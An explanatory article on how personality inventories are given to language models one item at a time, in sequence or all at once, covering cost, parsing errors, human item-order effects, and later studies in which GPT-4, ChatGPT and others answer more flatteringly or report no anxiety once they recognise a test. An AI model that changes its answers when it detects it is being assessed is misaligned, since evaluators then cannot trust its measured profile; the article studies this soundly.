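# Giving personality items to language models one at a time or as a whole inventory

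## What does a model see when items come one at a time, in sequence or all together?

Researchers who study the "personality" of language models mostly use questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. The researcher sends the model a statement like "I see myself as someone who is talkative", asks how well it applies, and turns the replies into scores for traits such as extraversion. Some researchers use the scores to compare models. Others give the model a description of a person, called a persona, and check whether it answers as that person would.

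A researcher giving a questionnaire to a model has to decide how many of its statements, or items, to present at once. This matters because the model's output depends on its weights, which were set in training, and on the text in its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account when it picks the next token. An earlier request has no influence unless software copies its text back into the window. Chat software does this at every turn, which is why a chatbot can refer to something from ten minutes ago. When an item is sent by itself in a fresh context, the window contains neither the other items nor the model's answers to them.

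### Items, keys and trait scores

Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry). *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) describes inventories ranging from ten items, two per trait, to 300. Its main instrument, the BFI-2, has 60 items, 12 per trait. The IPIP-NEO-120, which has 120 items, is often used in work on language models.

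The respondent usually answers on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with 3 as neutral. Some inventories use a scale of accuracy instead, such as the 50-item IPIP questionnaire in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), which has options from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate".

Agreeing with an item does not always indicate more of the trait. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of items for openness. Agreeing with "Love to daydream" counts towards openness, so the item is forward-keyed, while agreeing with "Do not like poetry" counts against it, so the item is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the researcher flips the answers to reverse-keyed items. On a five-point scale, this means subtracting each answer from 6, so that 1 becomes 5. The trait score is the average of the item scores for that trait.

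*R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a software framework for psychometric tests on language models, presents the older 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) with an instruction to return only the number of the chosen option. For example, a model might answer four of the inventory's extraversion items with 4, 2, 3 and 4.

| "I see myself as someone who..." | Key | Answer | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is talkative | forward | 4 | 4 |
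| is reserved | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| tends to be quiet | reverse | 3 | 3 |
| has an assertive personality | forward | 4 | 4 |

The item scores add up to 15, and the extraversion score is 15/4 = 3.75.

Suppose another model answers 4 to every item. Its item scores are 4, 2, 2 and 4, which average 3.0, the midpoint. If the questionnaire had contained only the two forward-keyed items, the model would have scored 4.0 and looked fairly extraverted. Questionnaires include reverse-keyed items mainly to catch this kind of response bias.

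Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn the idea into two formulas. Let F be the average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, both before any flipping. The trait estimate is 3 + (F − R)/2 and the bias estimate is (F + R)/2 − 3. For the model in the table, F is 4 and R is 2.5, so the trait estimate is 3.75 and the bias estimate is 0.25. For the model that always answers 4, the trait estimate is 3 and the bias estimate is 1.

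### Three ways to fill the context

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents software for giving questionnaires to language models, and its three presentation modes are a convenient way to classify methods of administration. The single-item mode puts each question in a new context, without the earlier questions and answers, which is separate-context administration. The sequential mode asks the questions one after another in the same conversation, with one call (a single request to the model) per question, and the model sees the whole exchange so far. The battery mode puts all the questions in one prompt, to be answered in one response, which is whole-inventory administration if the prompt contains the complete questionnaire.

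We write q₁ to qₘ for the items and a₁ to aₘ for the answers. We leave out the instructions and any persona because they are present in every mode.

| Mode | Name in QSTN | What answer aⱼ can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate-context | single-item | qⱼ |
| Sequential | sequential | q₁ to qⱼ, and a₁ to aⱼ₋₁ |
| Whole-inventory | battery | q₁ to qₘ, and a₁ to aⱼ₋₁ |

A model writes its response from beginning to end, so an answer cannot depend on later answers in any mode. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCBO* that later answers in simulated surveys can draw on earlier ones, but not the reverse. Models that write out some reasoning before they respond are a slight exception in the whole-inventory mode, since the reasoning may already contain a draft of answer 40 when the model prints answer 1.

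When the item "is reserved" from the example is given in a separate context, the model sees only that statement. In sequential administration, it also sees "is talkative" and its own answer of 4. In whole-inventory administration, it sees all of this plus the two later items, "tends to be quiet" and "has an assertive personality", which makes it fairly obvious what the questionnaire is about.

Only the whole-inventory mode shows the model later items before it gives its first answer. On item 1, separate-context and sequential administration are identical, because the model sees one question and no history. By item 120, a separate context still contains only one question, but sequential administration is much more like the whole-inventory mode, because both contexts contain all 120 items and 119 answers. The layout still differs, since each answer in a conversation comes right below its item,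 while the answers in a single response form a block after the list, and the model has to match answer 87 to item 87 across a long stretch of text.

These overlaps are useful in experiments. If a model answers item 1 differently in a separate context than in a whole inventory, the cause must be the other items or the changed instructions about output format, because there are no earlier answers to influence it. When each item has a separate context, the order of the items cannot affect the answers, because the model sees only one item in each context.

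Smaller batches fall between the extremes. With a batch size of 20, a 120-item inventory takes six prompts. When the model answers item 21, its prompt also contains items 22 to 40. If each batch gets a fresh context, the model no longer has the first 20 items or its answers to them.

The phrase "one at a time" is ambiguous in this literature because it fits both separate-context and sequential administration. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, write that they present the items "sequentially in the original order of each instrument". But their technical settings specify that every item is an independent single-turn request and that no conversation history passes between items. Their program sends the requests in that order, but the model never sees the order. Prompt templates can be just as ambiguous.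 The one in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) has slots for the instructions, the response scale and a single item, and a template like that would look the same in a fresh context as in the fortieth turn of a conversation.

The terms vary too. Sandhan and colleagues use "context-free" and Di Cursi and colleagues use "per-item" in place of QSTN's term, "single-item". Di Cursi and colleagues use "one-batch" for the whole inventory.

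### Calls, tokens and time

For a 120-item inventory, separate-context administration takes 120 short calls and whole-inventory administration takes one long call. Sequential administration also takes 120 calls, but each one resends the whole conversation so far along with one new item. The model therefore processes 1 + 2 + ... + 120 = 7,260 item texts, compared with 120 in either of the other modes. For a 300-item inventory, the total is 45,150. Meyer and colleagues ran a 300-item inventory with the earlier items left in context as a robustness check, and lost two models from that check because the graphics processors ran out of memory.

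Many systems reduce this repeated processing by caching their intermediate results for earlier text, so a new turn takes little more computation than the new item alone. Each sequential call must still wait for the previous answer, whereas separate-context calls can all run at the same time.

Kreutner and colleagues measured the difference with Llama-3.3-70B on a survey of 16 questions. The token counts are for one persona, and the times are for running all 7,530 personas three times each on two high-end graphics processors.

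| Mode | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time for the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate-context | 16 | 4,288 | 288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential | 16 | 8,216 | 288 | 9 h 29 min |
| Whole-inventory | 1 | 723 | 142 | 1 h 35 min |

The gap widens as the number of questions grows beyond sixteen. Based on these counts, each separate call uses 268 input tokens, each earlier exchange adds about 33 to a sequential call, and each further question adds about 30 to the single long prompt. At the same rates, 120 items would need about 32,000 input tokens in separate contexts, 266,000 in one conversation and 3,900 in a single prompt.

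Separate contexts are also expensive, because they repeat the instructions and the persona with every item. Li and colleagues divide the input into a shared part, which is sent once per prompt, and the questions, each of which is sent once whatever the batch size. With N questions in batches of C, the shared part is sent N/C times instead of N times. In the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, the shared part averages 491 tokens and a question about 71, so most of the text in a one-question prompt is repetition. Predicting every respondent's answers one question at a time would take about 14 billion input tokens. Li and colleagues estimate that this would cost at least $11,126 with GPT-6 Astra and $58,552 with Claude Fable 5. Their own batches, which also include some of the respondent's known answers as examples, cut the prompt tokens per question by 58% on average.

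Personality studies are smaller, but repeating items can still require many calls. Researchers often put the same item to the same model many times because the answer can vary from run to run. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses 30 repetitions per item. At that rate, a 120-item inventory would take 3,600 calls per model with each item in a separate context, but only 30 with the whole inventory in one prompt. Cost can therefore limit which experiments researchers run. Di Cursi and colleagues, who ask models to answer as 125 real Facebook users, needed 7,500 calls per model to go through the BFI-2 once item by item, and 125 to do so in single prompts. For item-by-item runs of GPT-4 on the users' texts, they used only the BFI-2 questionnaires, and they avoided repeating the most demanding set-ups with the 300-item inventory.

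### What goes wrong in long batches

A single long prompt is efficient as long as the model returns a usable answer for every item, and some models have not. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, first tried to put all 120 items of the IPIP-NEO-120 into one request. The DeepSeek model they used returned only around 50 answers, and ChatGPT returned at most 101. They settled on six groups of 20, which prevented missing answers but turned a whole-inventory study into a batched one.

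An incomplete response is easy to notice, but a skipped item in the middle can do more harm if the answers come back as a bare list of numbers, because position is then the only link between an answer and its item. Suppose the model in the earlier example leaves out "is reserved" and returns 4, 3, 4 for the other three items. A program that reads the list from the top assigns the 3 to "is reserved" and the last 4 to "tends to be quiet". Both of these items are reverse-keyed, so the item scores become 4, 3 and 2, and the average for extraversion is 3.0 instead of the correct 3.67. In a long inventory, one gap near the beginning would shift every later answer, and most of the shifted answers would be scored under a different trait. Two simple protections are to ask the model to repeat the item number beside each answer and to reject any response with the wrong number of answers.

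Some researchers use the prompt to try to prevent the problem. *UNICBench* (2026), a test of how well models count, sends all the questions about a document together. Its prompt includes the number of questions and instructions not to skip any and to return exactly that many numbers.

Answer quality can also fall before the format breaks. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed the same or nearly the same with fewer than 16 items per prompt on a news classification task and fewer than 8 on school mathematics, then collapsed as the batches kept growing. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, batches of more than 50 led to repetitive or malformed output. These thresholds are specific to the models and tasks tested, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for personality items. A drop in quality would be harder to detect with personality items,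 because they have no correct answers and a careless rating of 3 looks the same as a considered one.

Items sent in separate contexts can also fail, but each failure affects only that item. The model may decline to answer, say that the statement does not apply to an AI, or write a paragraph instead of a digit. Shao and colleagues sent such items up to five times in all and still had no valid answer for 13.3% of them, with rates from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. They average the remaining valid answers. *PsyAgent* (2026) instead enters a neutral 3 when the output contains no digit from 1 to 5. If "is reserved" were the unreadable item in the example, averaging the remaining answers would give 3.67 and entering a 3 would give 3.5. The difference is small for one item, but at DeepSeek's rate of missing answers, filling in 3s would pull the whole profile towards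 the middle. Meyer and colleagues avoid most of this with their open models by restricting the output to the valid options. This guarantees a usable digit but hides whether the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

### Current practice

No mode has become standard. Serapio-García and colleagues kept every item in its own context in their well-known validation work, while Salecha and colleagues gave models items in batches. Studies from 2025 and 2026 are just as divided, partly on principle. Meyer and colleagues use a fresh context for each item as the reference condition for all 56 models and as the only condition for the ten proprietary ones. Sandhan and colleagues call the same procedure a "Disney World" test, meaning an artificial setting, arguing that a model in real use is nearly always responding partway through a conversation, so they leave the earlier questions and answers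 in place. Kreutner and colleagues recommend the battery as the default for experiments with long persona prompts, mainly because it is much cheaper, but they want researchers to check it against the other modes for the model and task at hand.

Studies of other topics also use the whole-inventory mode. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), on adjusting a model's personality while it runs, puts all 44 BFI statements in one prompt. The model writes a short sentence about itself for each statement and returns the sentences as a single list, which GPT-4 then scores. A careful reader could notice a slip in the numbering from these sentences, but not from a list of digits. However, the model has read all 44 statements before it responds to the first. A BFI profile from this study therefore has the same items and scoring key as one collected in separate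 contexts, but the model produced it from quite different text.

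## How do the other items on a questionnaire affect human answers?

People normally answer a whole personality inventory in one sitting. By item 40, they have read 39 other statements and can remember at least some of their replies. An inventory's norms (the average scores and their spread in a reference group) and its published reliability figures come from sittings like this, so they already include any effect the items have on one another.

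Human norms come from people who answered the whole questionnaire, which complicates comparing them with a model's scores from separate contexts. Suppose a model scores 3.75 for extraversion with each item in a fresh context, and the human average is 3.25. The gap of 0.5 could come from a difference between the model and people, or from the fact that only the people saw the other items. If the same model scores 3.5 on the whole inventory, the change of procedure accounts for 0.25 of the gap, and the other 0.25 remains when both the model and the people see the full questionnaire.

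Researchers can split the gap this way because they can run a model under both conditions. They cannot do the same with people, who can't forget earlier items on request. The nearest substitute is to give each item to a different group, whose members answer nothing else. This gives an average for every item, and so an average trait score. But because no one answers two items, researchers cannot measure how strongly the items correlate or calculate internal consistency. Most of the human evidence comes from experiments that change the order of the items or what surrounds them.

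### The Clinton and Gore poll

The effect is easiest to see with two questions. On 6–7 September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 people whether they generally thought Bill Clinton, then US president, was "honest and trustworthy", and asked the same about Al Gore, the vice president. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* gives these details and credits the example to Moore (2002), *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*. The percentages below are from Kang (2026), *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*.

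| | Asked first | Asked second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest and trustworthy | 50% | 57% | +7 points |
| Gore honest and trustworthy | 68% | 60% | −8 points |

Gore led by 18 points when each man was asked about first, and by 3 when each was asked about second. With about 500 people in each half of the sample, the change in each man's result is between two and three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

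A simple form of consistency pressure would produce this pattern. Suppose a proportion r of people repeat their first answer when they hear the second question, and everyone else answers as if the second question had come first. Gore's rating should then change by r × (50 − 68) points when he is asked about second. His fall of 8 points gives r = 0.44, and Clinton's rise of 7 points gives r = 0.39, so both changes would be accounted for if about four in ten people repeated their first answer. Kang proves that this rule also implies that the share of people who give different answers about the two men is the same in both orders. In the poll, the shares were 22.1% and 22.5%.

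The rule cannot be the whole explanation. If r is 0.42 and the other people's opinions of the two men are unrelated, 29% should give different answers, well above the observed 22%. Presumably many people judged both men by their party or their administration. The rule also predicts larger order effects where the first-position ratings are further apart, but Kang cites an analysis of human survey data in which the correlation between order effect and rating gap was only 0.04.

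### Why earlier questions change later answers

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgement and chooses a response. Earlier questions can affect any of these steps.

Other items affect interpretation most when a question is unclear. In one of their own experiments, they asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. After neutral questions, 12.5% were in favour, compared with 27.5% after a block of questions about inflation, apparently because people took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. When the same questions were scattered through the questionnaire, only 8.8% were in favour. Personality items are usually clearer than this, but some leave room for interpretation.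 "Is reserved" could describe someone who is quiet or someone who is emotionally guarded, and people are more likely to read it as "quiet" just after "is talkative".

Earlier items can also bring a topic to mind, which psychologists call priming. Tourangeau and Rasinski found more support for legal abortion among people who had just answered four questions on women's rights than among those who had answered four on traditional values. Support among people given neutral questions fell in between. Everyone already understood what abortion was, so the earlier questions probably changed which beliefs they recalled. This explanation applies mainly to people with mixed views, because someone whose beliefs all point the same way will recall similar beliefs whatever came before. Earlier items can affect answers to a personality item in the same way if, for example, a person is lively at parties and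 silent in meetings.

An earlier question can supply a rule or a standard of comparison at the judgement step. In one survey, about half of Americans said they would let reporters from Communist countries work in the United States when that question came first. Nearly three quarters said so when the question followed one about American reporters in a Communist country, which made fairness seem relevant.

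In the last step, people may adjust an answer to fit what they have already said. Someone who has agreed that they are talkative might hesitate to agree that they tend to be quiet, even if both are true on different days. This consistency pressure depends on the answers the person gave, whereas priming depends at least partly on the questions alone. Tourangeau and Rasinski expect consistency pressure to be stronger when related questions are grouped together, whereas the priming effect in their abortion study was clearer when the earlier questions were scattered.

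Carryover can also make answers differ more. In one survey, fewer people called themselves "very happy" overall when they had just rated their marriage, perhaps because they took the general question to mean "apart from your marriage". People can also vary their answers to avoid looking extreme. The total effect is hard to predict because these tendencies oppose each other, and Tourangeau and Rasinski report several cases in which other researchers repeated a survey experiment and found no effect or the opposite one.

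Respondents may also work out what a questionnaire measures. *Do We Truly Sacrifice Truth for Simplicity* (Loiacono and Wilson, 2020) describes how people who see similar items together can guess that the answers should match, and answer accordingly. They can do this because they guess that the researcher expects it, even if they aren't particularly concerned about being consistent.

### Answers that the questionnaire creates

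These effects may arise because people do not have a ready answer to every question. Feldman and Lynch (1988), in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, argue that measurement can create the belief or intention it is supposed to record. Someone who has never considered whether they are assertive has to work out an answer on the spot, and can then use it again for a similar item. Under this theory, people reuse an earlier answer if it comes to mind easily and seems more informative than whatever else they can recall. When they do, part of the correlation between the two items comes from the questionnaire itself.

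In *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* (2005), Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz compared consumers who had answered a survey about what they intended to buy with similar consumers who had not. They used the survey data to estimate what both groups had intended beforehand, then looked at what each group bought. Across three field studies, the correlation between intentions and purchases was on average 58% greater among the surveyed consumers. Being asked seems to have brought their behaviour closer to their intentions. Personality is probably harder to change than a shopping plan, but a similar effect could inflate validity figures for personality tests, because the people whose behaviour researchers compare with their test scores have all taken the test.

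### Do personality items show the same effects?

The best-known evidence that other items affect people's answers is Knowles's *Item Context Effects on Personality Scales: Measuring Changes the Measure* (1988). Sparks, Cary and colleagues (2026) summarise its design in *Examining the Role of Item Sequencing of the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire‐15*. Knowles rearranged single-trait questionnaires so that each item appeared in every possible position. Answers to the same item correlated more strongly with the total score the later it appeared. With a fixed order, such a pattern could mean that the better items were at the end, but rotating the items rules that out.

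Hamilton and Shuminsky found a similar rise, which was stronger when people were less focused on themselves. One explanation is that a run of questions about yourself makes you more self-aware, and that this affects people less if they are already paying attention to themselves. *The Prediction of Students’ Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence* also describes the pattern in ability tests, where learning from the earlier problems is a plausible cause. But in clinical data from a 60-item questionnaire, *A proposed method to investigate reliability throughout a questionnaire* estimates that reliability rose on two scales and fell on another.

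If people use neighbouring items to decide how to answer, putting the items for one trait together should raise internal consistency. The studies that Loiacono and Wilson review have mixed results. Goodhue and Loiacono found a higher Cronbach's alpha in a website-quality survey when the items were grouped under a label naming what they measured. Davis and Venkatesh found no change in reliability between grouped and mixed items about new technology. Loiacono and Wilson conclude from their own experiment with adults that grouping inflates the statistics, and they recommend a fully random order. However, *Proximity of Items Does Not Necessarily Affect Their Correlation* reports two failed attempts to replicate the finding that items correlate more when they are close together.

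Pawirosetiko (2022), in *Considering construct strength and personality differences on susceptibility to context effects*, found that people interpreted a measure the same way whether its items were grouped or in random order, but that their average scores were higher when the order was random. This difference could matter for someone close to a diagnostic threshold.

Other experiments found that item order had very little effect on scores. Sparks and colleagues gave 600 people a 15-item questionnaire on feeling like a burden and feeling that one does not belong, in the standard order, with the two scales swapped, or in random order. Average scores on the burden scale, which runs from 6 to 42, were 13.7, 13.5 and 14.4. On the belonging scale, which runs from 9 to 63, all three averages were within 0.3 points of each other. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.91 and 0.98 throughout.

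*The Item Context Effect* tests this most directly for personality inventories, in four experiments with 4,895 people. Before completing two short personality scales, some participants answered unrelated items, some answered items keyed in the same or the opposite direction, and a control group answered no items beforehand. The answers and the correlations between items hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that item order is of little concern in personality assessment. They also report that measurement invariance did not hold, meaning that the statistical relationship between the items and the traits differed between groups, so the conclusion is less secure for reliability and structure than for average answers. Haas's *Individual differences influencing context effects in responding to items assessing conscientiousness in a personality test* compared a conscientiousness scale given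 alone with the same scale inside a full Big Five inventory and found no significant differences in scores.

Human averages on Big Five scales probably depend little on which other scales are in the questionnaire. But even the control group in *The Item Context Effect* answered the items of each short scale in one sitting, and so did the people who took the conscientiousness scale alone. Because these experiments only compare people who answered several items together, they don't show what the norms would be if each answer came from a person who had seen only that item.

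Showing people one item at a time does not solve this problem. *Presenting Survey Items One at a Time Compared to All at Once* compared the two formats in more than 3,300 people who took a questionnaire on moral values. The questionnaire's scales correlated with political views and gender to almost the same degree in both formats. Only three of the ten comparisons differed significantly, one with an effect size of 0.04. But people who see one item per screen still remember the previous screens, so the equivalent comparison for a language model is between sequential and whole-inventory administration. The experiment has no counterpart to separate-context administration.

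### Which explanations could apply to a language model?

A text predictor could show some of these effects without anything like a human memory or self-image, because the information they require is in the context window. Other effects depend on things that are not in the window.

| Explanation in people | What it depends on | Possible counterpart in a text predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Other items clarify a vague item | Wording of the other items | Yes, if they are in the context |
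| Earlier items bring a topic to mind | Associations between topics | Yes, through associations learned in training |
| The respondent works out what is being measured | A recognisable pattern in the items | Yes, and more easily if the questionnaire was in the training data |
| A later answer repeats or matches earlier ones | The earlier answers | Yes, as the continuation of a pattern |
| The respondent wants to seem consistent or moderate | A self-image and an audience | Only the resulting pattern, which a model could imitate |
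| Questions make the respondent more self-aware | Attention to oneself | No obvious one |
| A new answer becomes a lasting belief | Long-term memory | Only while the answer remains in the context |

Consistency appears in two rows because the same behaviour can have different causes. A person who has agreed with "is talkative" might avoid contradicting it because they would feel foolish. A model might avoid it because, in its training text, people who call themselves talkative rarely call themselves quiet a few lines later. Researchers could not tell these causes apart from the scores alone.

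A person's answers on Monday may influence their answers on Friday, whereas a model's answers in one context don't carry over to a new one. Within one sitting, a person at item 120 has probably forgotten most of the earlier items and answers, while the model still has them word for word in its context. A whole-inventory prompt resembles a paper questionnaire, where people can look ahead, and sequential administration resembles an interview. Using the format that people were given makes a comparison with human norms fairer, but the other items could still affect the model and the people for different reasons and by different amounts.

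## Why do answers become more flattering when more items are visible?

People who realise that a questionnaire measures their personality can shift their answers towards what others generally approve of, which psychologists call social desirability bias. On a Big Five inventory, this means higher scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower scores for neuroticism. A language model that sees twenty statements about parties, tidiness and worry has much more evidence of what the questionnaire is for than a model that sees one. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this affects the scores.

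### GPT-4 with one item and with twenty

The researchers ran 30 trials using a 100-item Big Five questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained between 1 and 20 items and started a new context, so nothing carried over between batches. The instructions were close to those that people receive, plus a request to reply with exactly as many numbers as there were items.

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change | Change in human standard deviations |
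|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +0.96 | 1.42 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 | 1.11 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +0.77 | 1.40 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 | 1.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.73 | 0.89 |

(Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.01 from the gap between the two scores.)

All five traits moved in the socially desirable direction, by 0.82 points on average. The last column gives the changes in standard deviations of human scores. The average is 1.20, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. Extraversion looks less affected in these units mainly because people vary more on it.

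Batch size therefore greatly changes how GPT-4's personality appears. With one item per prompt, it appears to have no strong leanings apart from being fairly agreeable, but with twenty it looks unusually organised, curious, kind and calm.

### Did the models recognise a personality test?

Salecha and colleagues think the models infer from the items that they are being assessed and change their answers as a result. To test whether the models could make this inference, they showed each one five randomly chosen items and checked whether it could identify them as part of a personality survey. They also compared batch sizes of 1 and 10 across eight models.

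| Model | Average change from 1 to 10 items | In human standard deviations | Recognised the survey from 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 | not given |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 | over 90% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 | over 90% (Claude 3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 | over 90% (Claude 3) |
| Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | not given |
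| Llama 3 | 0.67 | 0.98 | over 90% |

The changes in this table are absolute, so they show how far the scores moved but not which way. The researchers report that all the models moved in the approved direction.

Models that recognised the survey more often tended to show more bias, but not always. GPT-4 and Llama 3 nearly always recognised it, and their answers shifted most. Claude 3 also recognised it over 90% of the time, but Claude 3 Haiku's answers shifted less than those of GPT-3.5, which recognised it less than half the time. The paper gives only one recognition figure for Claude 3, so Haiku may have recognised the survey less often than Opus.

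The researchers also conclude that larger and newer models are more biased. This holds within each family, with GPT-4 shifting more than GPT-3.5, Llama 3 more than Llama 2, and Opus more than Haiku. It is less clear across families, since text-davinci-002, the oldest model in the table, shifted slightly more than Haiku. All of these models are now several generations old, and eight models are too few to separate the effects of size, age and training method.

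Better evidence for recognition comes from a test in which the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey but gave it only one item per prompt. Its scores moved in the approved direction about as much as they did with five items per prompt and no announcement. The context contained no other items or earlier answers to copy, so the announcement must have caused the shift.

Recognition doesn't fully explain why the shift grows with batch size, though. GPT-4 recognised the survey more than nine times in ten when shown five items, but its average shift still rose from 0.71 points with ten items to 0.82 with twenty. This difference is small and could be noise, or it could come from the larger number of earlier answers in each batch.

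### Checks on keying, wording and order

A simpler explanation, that GPT-4 agreed more readily with everything in longer batches, may account for part of the shift but not all of it. If that were the only cause, a questionnaire made up entirely of reverse-keyed items would have pushed openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness down. The researchers wrote such a version by adding negations to the items, and the average shift fell from 0.81 to about 0.37 points, or 0.54 human standard deviations. In a version with only forward-keyed items, it was 0.76 points. It is hard to say how much of the shift comes from this response bias, because negated items also differ in wording and may be harder to interpret.

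The shift is unlikely to come from GPT-4 recalling the published items and their typical answers word for word, because the researchers found a similar shift with items they had paraphrased by hand. However, a paraphrased personality test is still easy to recognise as one.

The shift was also much the same whether the items appeared in their original order, were shuffled within each trait or were all shuffled together. It persisted at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). These checks show that the effect is robust to many details of the procedure, but they don't establish why it occurs.

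### Neutral answers as a rival explanation

When GPT-4 was given items one at a time, its scores were all fairly close to the midpoint of 3. Perhaps it often chose 3 because an isolated statement made little sense for an AI, and gave more definite answers when it had a whole list to fill in. If its definite answers were flattering anyway, larger batches would produce a flattering profile even if the model didn't recognize that it was being tested.

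To calculate how many neutral answers this would take, suppose GPT-4 answered 3 to a proportion w of the items when it saw them alone, and answered the rest as it did in batches of twenty. The single-item score would then be (1 − w) times as far from 3 as the batch score. For openness, the distances are 0.31 and 1.09, so 1 − w is 0.28 and w is 72%. The same calculation gives 55% for agreeableness, 79% for conscientiousness, 87% for neuroticism and 100% for extraversion.

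These proportions are high and uneven, but not absurd. A statement about parties is harder to apply to a chatbot than one about being considerate, so GPT-4 could have been more neutral about extraversion than about agreeableness. Alternatively, a larger batch may shift every trait by a similar amount in the approved direction. This pattern is simpler, and a constant shift of 0.82 points fits all five changes to within 0.14. Still, an average of 3.00 could come from neutral answers, from equal numbers of 2s and 4s, or from agreeing with forward- and reverse-keyed items alike. Distinguishing these requires the individual answers, which are in the full conversations that Salecha and colleagues have published.

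The profile from larger batches is flattering under both explanations, but the meaning of the single-item profile depends on which one is right. Separate contexts avoid a distortion if recognition causes the shift, but if neutral answers cause it, they hide how the model describes itself when it does commit to an answer.

The announcement test can't distinguish between the two explanations, because telling GPT-4 that it is completing a personality survey both reveals that it is being assessed and makes clear that it should rate the statement as if it applied. Either could have changed the scores. Some other experiments would give different results under each explanation.

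| Experiment | If recognition causes the shift | If definite answers replace neutral ones |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 3s among the single-item answers | No particular number | More than half, and nearly all for extraversion |
| Use a disagreeable persona that scores 2 for agreeableness with single items | The score rises in a larger batch | The score falls further below 2 |
| Use statements that people neither approve nor disapprove of | Little change in a larger batch | Answers move away from 3 in both directions |
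| Put one personality item among 19 questions on unrelated topics | Little change | The answer moves away from 3 |

The persona experiment would be the most informative because the two explanations predict opposite changes. The experiment with unrelated questions would be less informative because it tests only the idea that any long list leads to definite answers. GPT-4 might instead have needed to see other personality items before it treated the statement as being about itself.

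More recent models can give very definite answers to isolated items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* gave models available in early 2026 each item in a fresh conversation. On its scale for deference, which includes withholding judgement, every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. Scores ranged from 2.12 to 4.44 for boldness and from 1.81 to 4.35 for verbosity. The items describe things chatbots do, such as matching the length of a response to the question, so a model has less reason to treat them as inapplicable. This fits the idea that GPT-4 was neutral specifically about human activities. But the models are also newer than GPT-4, and the study did not include larger batches, so it cannot show whether definite single-item answers make the batch effect smaller.

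### Anxiety questionnaires in a therapy session

An experiment with clinical questionnaires complicates the link between recognising a test and giving flattering answers. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (first released December 2025, revised July 2026), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. They asked each model open questions about its past, fears and relationships, and assured it that it could trust the therapist. They then gave it a range of clinical and personality questionnaires while it stayed in the client role, either with one question per turn or with the whole questionnaire in a single prompt.

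The GAD-7, for example, is a seven-item screening questionnaire for anxiety. Each item has a score from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 21. For people, the mild range starts at 5, the moderate range at 10 and the severe range at 15.

| Model and mode | One item per turn | Whole questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Extended Thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, Standard | 7 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, Instant | 0 | 0 |
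| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

ChatGPT's scores show the same tendency as GPT-4's in the earlier experiment. When it could see the whole questionnaire, it reported no anxiety. On a worry questionnaire scored from 16 to 80, its Extended Thinking mode scored 80 when given one item per turn and 16 when given the whole list. Gemini's anxiety scores instead rose with the whole list, going from mild to severe in Fast mode.

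Khadangi and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok often identified a complete questionnaire and then gave answers near the healthy end of the scale, while Gemini often identified it and still reported symptoms. Even in this first experiment, identifying the questionnaire did not always lead to healthier answers.

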